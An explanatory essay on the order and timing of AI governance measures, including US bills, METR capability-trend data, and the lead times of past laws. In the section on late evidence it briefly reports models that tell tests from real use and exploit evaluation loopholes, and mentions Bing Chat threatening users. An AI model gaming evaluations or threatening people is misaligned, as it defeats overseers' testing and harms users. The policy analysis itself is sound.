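# Sequencing AI Governance Measures When Capabilities Change Fast

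## What sequencing means and why speed makes it difficult

Sequencing in public policy means choosing the order and timing of measures, based partly on what policymakers expect each one to make possible later. Every field of regulation involves sequencing, since no government has the votes, staff and expertise to do everything at once. AI governance, meaning the laws, agencies and company practices that oversee artificial intelligence, has the added difficulty that AI systems can change a great deal between the drafting of a rule and the day it takes effect.

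Suppose a legislature can pass only one AI law this year. It could require developers to publish their safety plans and test results, require them to submit their most advanced models for testing before release, or give an agency the power to block a release. These options depend on one another. An agency that can block models but has no test results must guess or take the developer's word, and test results do little good if nobody has the authority to act on them. The United States was roughly in that second position after October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the federal government. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that if the Commerce Department had learned that a dangerous model was about to be released, it was unclear what the government could have done.

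In December 2026 the US Congress faces a version of this choice as it considers three serious bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a common design: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations for advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. Under the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the three, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Even when Congress puts all the measures into one bill, it still has to choose their sequence by setting the starting dates.

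All three bills concern frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable of their time. Anderljung, Korinek and others introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper, for models that might be capable enough to severely threaten public safety. A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026. Laws usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, more than any developer had used by then, and the EU's AI Act set one at 10²⁵. Anderljung and Korinek conceded that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

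That proxy is getting worse. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules for individual models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. A legal definition, and every measure that depends on it, can therefore go out of date even if nobody crosses the definition's threshold.

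### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to regulate home taping. The personal computer made most of the Act obsolete almost at once.

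The mismatch is larger with AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now produce most of the code at the leading developers, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. His company has a stake in how people see AI's progress, but the worry is also common outside the industry. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on the future of European AI governance, most respondents expected AI development to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade.

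Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 4.2 every year. The estimate predates 2024, and the rate may have changed. If the rate held, that computing power would grow more than eightfold during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait.

A faster legislature would still face a problem of knowledge called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

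Large language models show the risks of both acting early and waiting. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it was much less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law from that period could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. But a commenter in the European survey noted that a market can settle into an unsafe state once a technology is in wide use, and gave the example of ChatGPT, which they thought hardly fits with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

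Speed worsens the dilemma. With a slow technology, a legislature may get several attempts between the point where it knows too little and the point where change becomes too difficult. It can pass a modest law, watch what happens and amend it. If that interval shrinks to two or three years, the legislature may get only one attempt, and a poor choice of order is hard to repair. Fast development also brings evidence sooner, which helps somewhat. For example, Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025, and by June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was writing that the risks had become undeniable "in the last few months" and that binding rules should follow.

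Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several options open and preferring paths that people can correct, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) says that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and that Collingridge also criticised the dilemma. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge stressed chronology while other scholars stressed uncertainty. Uncertainty probably matters more for AI, because evidence seldom arrives all at once and legislators may have to vote while experts still disagree about what it means.

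The same remedies apply to laws. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat AI policies as provisional and provide for revision and rollback from the start, because early interventions can set a course that is hard to correct with later regulation. Economists and political scientists call this lock-in, meaning that an early choice persists because it has become hard to change.

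Policymakers can respond in three broad ways. Incremental governance means adopting small measures and adjusting them as evidence comes in. Anticipatory governance means preparing institutions, powers or rules for developments that have not yet happened. Precautionary governance means restricting a potentially harmful activity before anyone has proved it dangerous. The strictest form keeps the restriction in place until the developer proves the activity safe.

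The meanings of these labels vary. Winter and Bullock reject "anticipatory governance", meaning detailed rules that regulators write based on a forecast. They favor what they call optionality, in which governments build up information, skills and legal authority so that they can act in several different ways later. That approach is also anticipatory in the broader sense of the term.

### The measures, from lightest to strictest

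The main forms of oversight run roughly as follows, in order of how much they constrain a developer.

| Measure | What it requires, and of whom |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety plans and test results. They do not have to meet any particular standard of safety. |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Developers tell the authorities about serious safety failures. Employers may not punish staff who report dangers. |
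| Government testing capacity | The state hires experts and sets up secure ways to examine models. Developers give them access, voluntarily or by law. |
| Third-party testing | Developers submit their models or safety practices to an assessor independent of them. |
| Blocking power | An agency may stop the training or release of a model, or have it withdrawn. The developer must comply. |
| Limits on the pace of development | Developers keep the growth of capabilities, or of what goes into producing them, within bounds that a regulator enforces. |

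The order is a poor guide to how much work each measure requires of the government. Testing capacity, for instance, may take the government years of recruitment to build, even if it places almost no burden on developers.

American states have mostly adopted lighter measures. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal testing capacity is in a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

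Who should do third-party testing is still disputed. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private assessors under government inspection, and wants them to assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

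Powers to block AI models differ in whether the government must justify stopping a release or the developer must justify going ahead. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, describes a Senate draft under which the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The MONITOR Act goes further and creates a licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence is thin and the regulator hasn't decided, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but not under a licensing regime.

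Limits on the pace of AI development are the newest governance measure to appear in a bill. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities or development inputs grow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating the time at which developers build AI above a given level of capability. This is a policy for slowing the technology down, whereas the similarly named "pacing problem" is the law's lag behind technology.

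### What "first" can mean

A proposal to "start with transparency" or "start with testing" is ambiguous, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes talking about different things.

It may mean first enacted, which is how most political argument uses the word. By that measure disclosure came first in the American states.

"First" may mean first to take effect, which can differ greatly from the order of passage. Under the SAFE AI Act, one vote would enact every measure, but a power near the strict end of the table would take effect almost immediately. If the testing provisions are among those that take effect after 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model during that time without any mandatory tests to inform the decision. This arrangement may still be sensible for emergencies.

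Voluntary schemes also involve sequencing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed with a White House task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

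"First" may also mean first to be prepared. Every measure has a lead time, the time from the decision to adopt it until it works in practice. Winter and Bullock expect that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing lawful, flexible powers will take years. A measure that a government hopes to use last, or never, may therefore need the earliest start. The one-law-a-year legislature could vote for disclosure now and also fund the testers whom a blocking power would later depend on, although a list of that year's laws would show only disclosure.

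### Who decides, and what they want

Legislators need a majority to pass a law, and they do not all want it for the same reason. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, cites Congress's failure to regulate social media as the reason to act now. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, wanted rules that keep pace "without undermining American innovation". That version aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. The three bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, while the Senate draft from September would override state AI laws. A legislator who cares most about preemption, the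 question of whether federal law overrides state law, may accept a weaker or stricter bill to get their preferred answer.

To make the measures work, agencies need staff, access to models and clear legal authority. They also need enough distance from politics for their findings to be trusted. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House has so far preferred agreements to statutes. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September. Voluntary agreements let an administration move quickly, but when they are unpublished, outsiders have little to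 check the companies against.

Companies want rules they can plan around and room to release their products. Some also ask for binding oversight. Amodei's June proposal included a power to block models, with safeguards against political favouritism. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and likely to forestall stronger regulation. Hashim writes as a critic, but a company's preferred statutory text can differ from its general position, and lawmakers mostly work from the text.

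Advocates and researchers disagree about the purpose of the sequence. Lifland and colleagues want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, so they care most about reaching limits on the pace of development. The American Enterprise Institute report recommends starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Winter and Bullock oppose heavy early regulation, but they urge people who favour it to support capacity-building in the meantime because capacity-building measures can pass. Their advice assumes that a modest law leaves room for a stricter one later, or even makes it more likely, a pattern political scientists call a ratcheting-up sequence. Hashim's complaint about the Anthropic draft assumes instead that a weak law can use up the political opportunity to pass a stricter one.

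## Estimating how much time there is

Whether a modest first law leaves time for a stricter one depends on how long governments take to put a measure in place and how fast AI systems improve. Planners can look up the lead times of past laws fairly easily, but the rate of AI improvement is harder to determine, and researchers revised their estimates of it several times in 2026.

### Measuring the speed of AI progress

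The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. The time horizon measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks the model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the predicted chance is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

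A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and only 89 days for models since 2024. Some of that speed came from the new tasks, since the old ones gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

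METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites *The Information*, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

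METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that last eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

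### Evidence from inside the companies

Public models lag behind what the companies have in-house, so METR also studied one company from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

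The published evidence for this comes mostly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

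Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR had more freedom to publish its general conclusions, so a planner has to decide how far to trust METR's reading of data that other outsiders can't see. It helps that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although it does accept free use of the models.

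The evidence also arrived late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is about one doubling at the latest rate.

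OpenAI published a second set of figures, for its pretraining loss, in November. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

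Loss misses part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

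Both sets of figures might also reflect a single jump. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but thinks the company's internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the data well.

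A single jump brings every future date forward by the same amount, while a lasting acceleration brings later dates forward by more than earlier ones, so slow legislation loses the most time. The Anthropic data favour at least some lasting acceleration. The OpenAI data are harder to interpret because all the fast progress falls within a few months.

### How long a law takes

A law's lead time starts before the vote. Officials draft a proposal, often after a consultation, and the legislature debates and passes it. The law then enters into force, though its main duties may apply only later. A regulator or standards body sets out in technical detail how companies can comply, and the regulator hires people who can judge whether they have. The regulator can bring its first case only after all of this is done.

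Britain's Online Safety Act went through all these stages. The government published its plans in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022. Parliament passed it in September 2023, and it became law with royal assent in October. Ofcom, the regulator, issued the first codes of practice in December 2024. The duties on illegal content applied from March 2025, and Ofcom imposed its first fine under the Act in October 2025. The whole process took six and a half years. It could have taken longer, but the government had confirmed Ofcom as the regulator in 2020, so Ofcom could recruit while Parliament was still debating the bill.

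The table leaves out drafting and starts from the formal proposal. Adoption means signature or, in Britain, royal assent.

| Law | Proposal | Adoption | Main duties apply | Months to adoption | Further months until duties apply | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 51 | 25 | 76 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 38 | 14 | 52 |
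| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | February 2024 | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content | March 2022 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| California's SB 53 on frontier AI | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

California's twelve months slightly understates how long the law took, because legislators had already spent much of 2024 on an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law and needed less new administrative structure than the others.

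Enforcement takes longer still. France's data protection regulator imposed the first large GDPR fine, on Google, eight months after the law began to apply. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, on the social network X, 22 months after the act began to apply in full.

### Doublings per law

The comparison itself is one division:

doublings during the process = lead time ÷ doubling time

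The EU AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, and SB 53 took 12. The table also includes the 18 months between the SAFE AI Act's passage and the date most of its measures would take effect. The figures in brackets show how much the time horizon would grow over each period.

| Length of process | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
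| 12 months | 1.7 doublings (3.3 times) | 3 doublings (8 times) |
| 18 months | 2.6 doublings (5.9 times) | 4.5 doublings (23 times) |
| 40 months | 5.7 doublings (52 times) | 10 doublings (1,024 times) |

Suppose the best model can now do a task that takes a person one work week. By the end of a 12-month process, the best model could do tasks that take a person three to eight weeks. Legislators could plausibly write a law with that range in mind. After 40 months, the tasks would take a person about a year at the slower rate of progress and about 20 years at the faster one. Nobody has tested a model on tasks anywhere near 20 years long, so that figure mostly shows how far the trend would have to be extrapolated.

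The table also assumes a constant doubling time. If a planner started a 40-month process and assumed a doubling every seven months, they would expect 5.7 doublings before it ended. If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months after the first year, there would be 9.5.

A steadily shrinking doubling time can make little difference at first and a very large one later. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r < 1, then n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. With a first doubling of four months and each one 10% shorter than the last, a 12-month process spans 3.4 doublings instead of 3. By month 36 there have been about 22 doublings instead of 9, and at month 40 the formula gives infinitely many. Something would interrupt such growth first, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take. Still, when the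 trend is in doubt, a one-year law is much safer than a three-year law because an error in the rate has little time to build up.

### Why the comparison can mislead

Each doubling of an AI's time horizon can represent a different gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that they hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem.

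Harm may not grow steadily with each doubling. A model either can or cannot break into a particular bank's systems, and it might gain that ability within one doubling or go through several without gaining it. A legislature can't predict which from the number of doublings.

The benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR found that models do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks needing judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth,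 which gave models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools.

Gains on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. By February, METR (2026) thought the tools had probably begun to speed developers up, but it considered its new data very weak evidence of how much.

Some researchers conclude from such evidence that governments have far more time than the doublings suggest. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will take decades to spread, because organisations must change how they work before they benefit. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around it, which took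 about 40 years.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds data from inside the AI companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's chart gave time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, AI performance on real work would trail the chart by 18 months at the latest doubling rate, or about three years at the old one. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay.

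People have nevertheless taken up AI quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, although adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. These figures are consistent with the argument from electricity, since a company can pay for AI without reorganising around it.

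The argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for harms that need wide adoption, such as job losses across an industry. A government worried about those probably has time to watch and adjust. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where one capable user may be enough, and for AI research inside AI companies, where the developers are also the first adopters. A government that acts early enough for one risk can therefore be too late for another.

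Forecasters are also unsure about the trend itself. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away.

### What a planner should write down

With this much disagreement, a single date would be falsely precise. A planner can instead give a range and record the assumption behind each end.

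A government might want mandatory testing in place before AI models can do month-long software tasks half the time. A month is four work weeks, or two doublings from the level METR reported in November 2026. Models would get there around the end of June 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in January 2028 if each takes seven. If the reported level is also wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the range widens to between February 2027 and autumn 2028. For performance in real workplaces, taking Naam's 33-fold gap at face value could move the latest date to 2031.

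A law proposed in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would apply in January 2028. A 40-month process starting then would end in May 2030, too late in every version except Naam's. The lead time should also have a range, because a testing law needs expert staff and secure facilities, which SB 53 did not need.

Beside the range, the planner should note what would change it:

- **OpenAI's next few models.** If gw is right about the backlog, the loss should soon return to something like its old, slower decline. Another year at 0.156 would make the early dates more likely.
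- **Tasks that need judgment.** An AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use would weaken the case for the late dates.
- **The gap between benchmarks and real work.** If the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure internally start catching up with METR's chart, the planner should drop the extra years taken from Naam.
- **The redacted evidence.** Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Its contents could move the range either way.
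- **Progress on the law.** A missed legislative session or late technical standards can cost a year, whatever the technology does.

The note also needs an early review date. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. On 5 March, after METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's newest model at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra still thought the estimate was enough to revise the forecast after seven weeks.

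## Deciding how much to do before the evidence arrives

A government has to decide what to do about AI even though its forecasts can go out of date in seven weeks. It can wait and rely on existing law, move in small steps, restrict the technology as a precaution, or build up the means to regulate later. People who favor different options often agree about how fast AI is improving and disagree mostly about which mistakes a government could still undo.

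### Why the evidence comes late

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evidence dilemma to AI systems gaining capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies responded to this possible risk by releasing the models with extra safeguards. A legislature would have taken much longer to act on the same inconclusive results.

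Better tests would help, but reliable testing is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Some policymakers want more evidence before they pass a law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too strict a demand for evidence can stop anyone from gathering it.

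Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. If only disclosure would produce proof of danger, lawmakers who wait for that proof before requiring disclosure will get neither the proof nor the disclosure.

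Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule to escape this circle. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures for AI, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they found that the United States and Britain each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute.

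Companies may worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, the disclosed information will have persuaded policymakers that stricter rules are needed, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. That is a fair answer if officials have the skill to judge what companies disclose.

The paper also compares today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can misuse such appeals, but not whether a particular doubt about AI is mistaken. The paper is closer to its opponents' position than its title suggests. In one of its main targets, a 2024 article, seventeen researchers ask for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues mostly disagree with them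 about how much to require in the meantime.

### Waiting and relying on existing law

Law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their first premise is that people who legislate quickly for a new technology get the details wrong.

They also argue that such mistakes last, because businesses reorganise around a statute and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it. Regulatory mistakes in a large market can also spread to other places. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, which spread the use of potentially toxic flame retardants.

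Finally, they assume that the common law, which judges develop case by case, can handle most harms in the meantime. If a chatbot defames someone or an autonomous system causes an accident, a court can ask the usual questions about defective design and negligence. Lawsuits also uncover facts about failures that no one drafting a statute could have predicted.

But a court can compensate people only after something has gone wrong, and some harms are too large to compensate. The newsletter Transformer pointed out in 2024 that, ideally, nobody will ever have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe. The legal advice that Casper and colleagues quote also weakens the claim that lawsuits reveal facts, because companies that fear lawsuits have a reason not to write down the dangers that lawsuits should reveal.

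Dickinson and Frazier answer that waiting for courts is better than making mistakes quickly. They would allow narrow, temporary statutes on top of the common law where a risk is truly novel and affects whole systems. This division between courts and Congress is sensible for harms that courts see often, such as defamation and accidents. But for a sudden danger, Congress would have to notice the gap and pass a statute before the harm arrives, so the problem of lead time returns.

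Even some opponents of heavy regulation now want a law. In an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to limit what the next Congress can pass. He sees this as an opening for light-touch rules that address the core concerns.

### Moving in small steps

The classic defence of gradual policymaking is *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959). Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. In theory, the administrator could rank every relevant value and compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls, but that would take a huge amount of research. A more practical administrator would choose a simple goal, such as steady prices, and set most other values aside.

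*Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of the theory, explains how this method is supposed to avoid serious mistakes. Policymakers compare only options that differ slightly from each other, and they return to the same problem repeatedly. Each important interest has a watchdog that objects if a policy neglects that interest. Lindblom thought this bargaining often took better account of society's values than trying to think everything through in advance.

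A legislature could pass an AI reporting law, study the reports and then amend the law. This method suits a subject that nobody understands well enough to regulate in one attempt. But it only works if somebody notices each mistake, society can survive it, and the correction comes in time. At the current pace of progress, a legislature that amended its law after 18 months could be relying on evidence about models that hardly anyone still used. Finding people to watch for mistakes is also a problem, because the future victims of an AI disaster don't know who they are and can't lobby.

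Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* raises a problem with governments responding to AI's effects on jobs, growth and safety as they appear. This approach works if the effects grow gradually, but AI systems might stay just short of some important ability for months and then gain it through a minor improvement.

Defenders of small steps can cite CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of American state bills up to June 2026. It found that the most restrictive bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Passing a modest law gives officials something to correct later, which a failed bill does not. Small steps are therefore reasonable for frequent, limited harms, but much riskier for a harm that might happen only once.

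### Restricting first

Advocates of precaution argue that if an AI system could cause an irreversible disaster, society might never get the chance to learn from the mistake. They add that developers know more about their systems than regulators do and profit from releasing them. For both reasons, they think the developer should have to show that a system is safe.

Winter and Bullock point out that the precautionary principle has several versions. The strictest would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. The EU endorses a milder version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against those of failing to regulate. Some scholars limit the principle to catastrophes. They argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as the extinction of all life, outweighs a large chance of a finite benefit.

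Winter and Bullock object that restrictions can also cause disasters, or fail to prevent them. Advanced AI might help avert a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the argument from infinite losses can be made against restrictions as well as for them. If democracies held back, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. They also cite nuclear power, where regulation arguably kept a clean source of energy too expensive and left people breathing polluted air.

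A supporter of precaution can reply that delay only postpones most benefits, while some harms are permanent. Winter and Bullock rely instead on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is a weak guide to a technology whose military uses, by their own account, might be as significant as those of nuclear fission. Their point about other countries is harder to answer. Precaution is easier to defend for one model with a known dangerous ability than for AI research as a whole, because a narrow restriction gives up fewer benefits.

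### Building capacity without yet regulating

Winter and Bullock's own proposal, "radical optionality", rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that matters so much to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
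4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until transformative AI exists.

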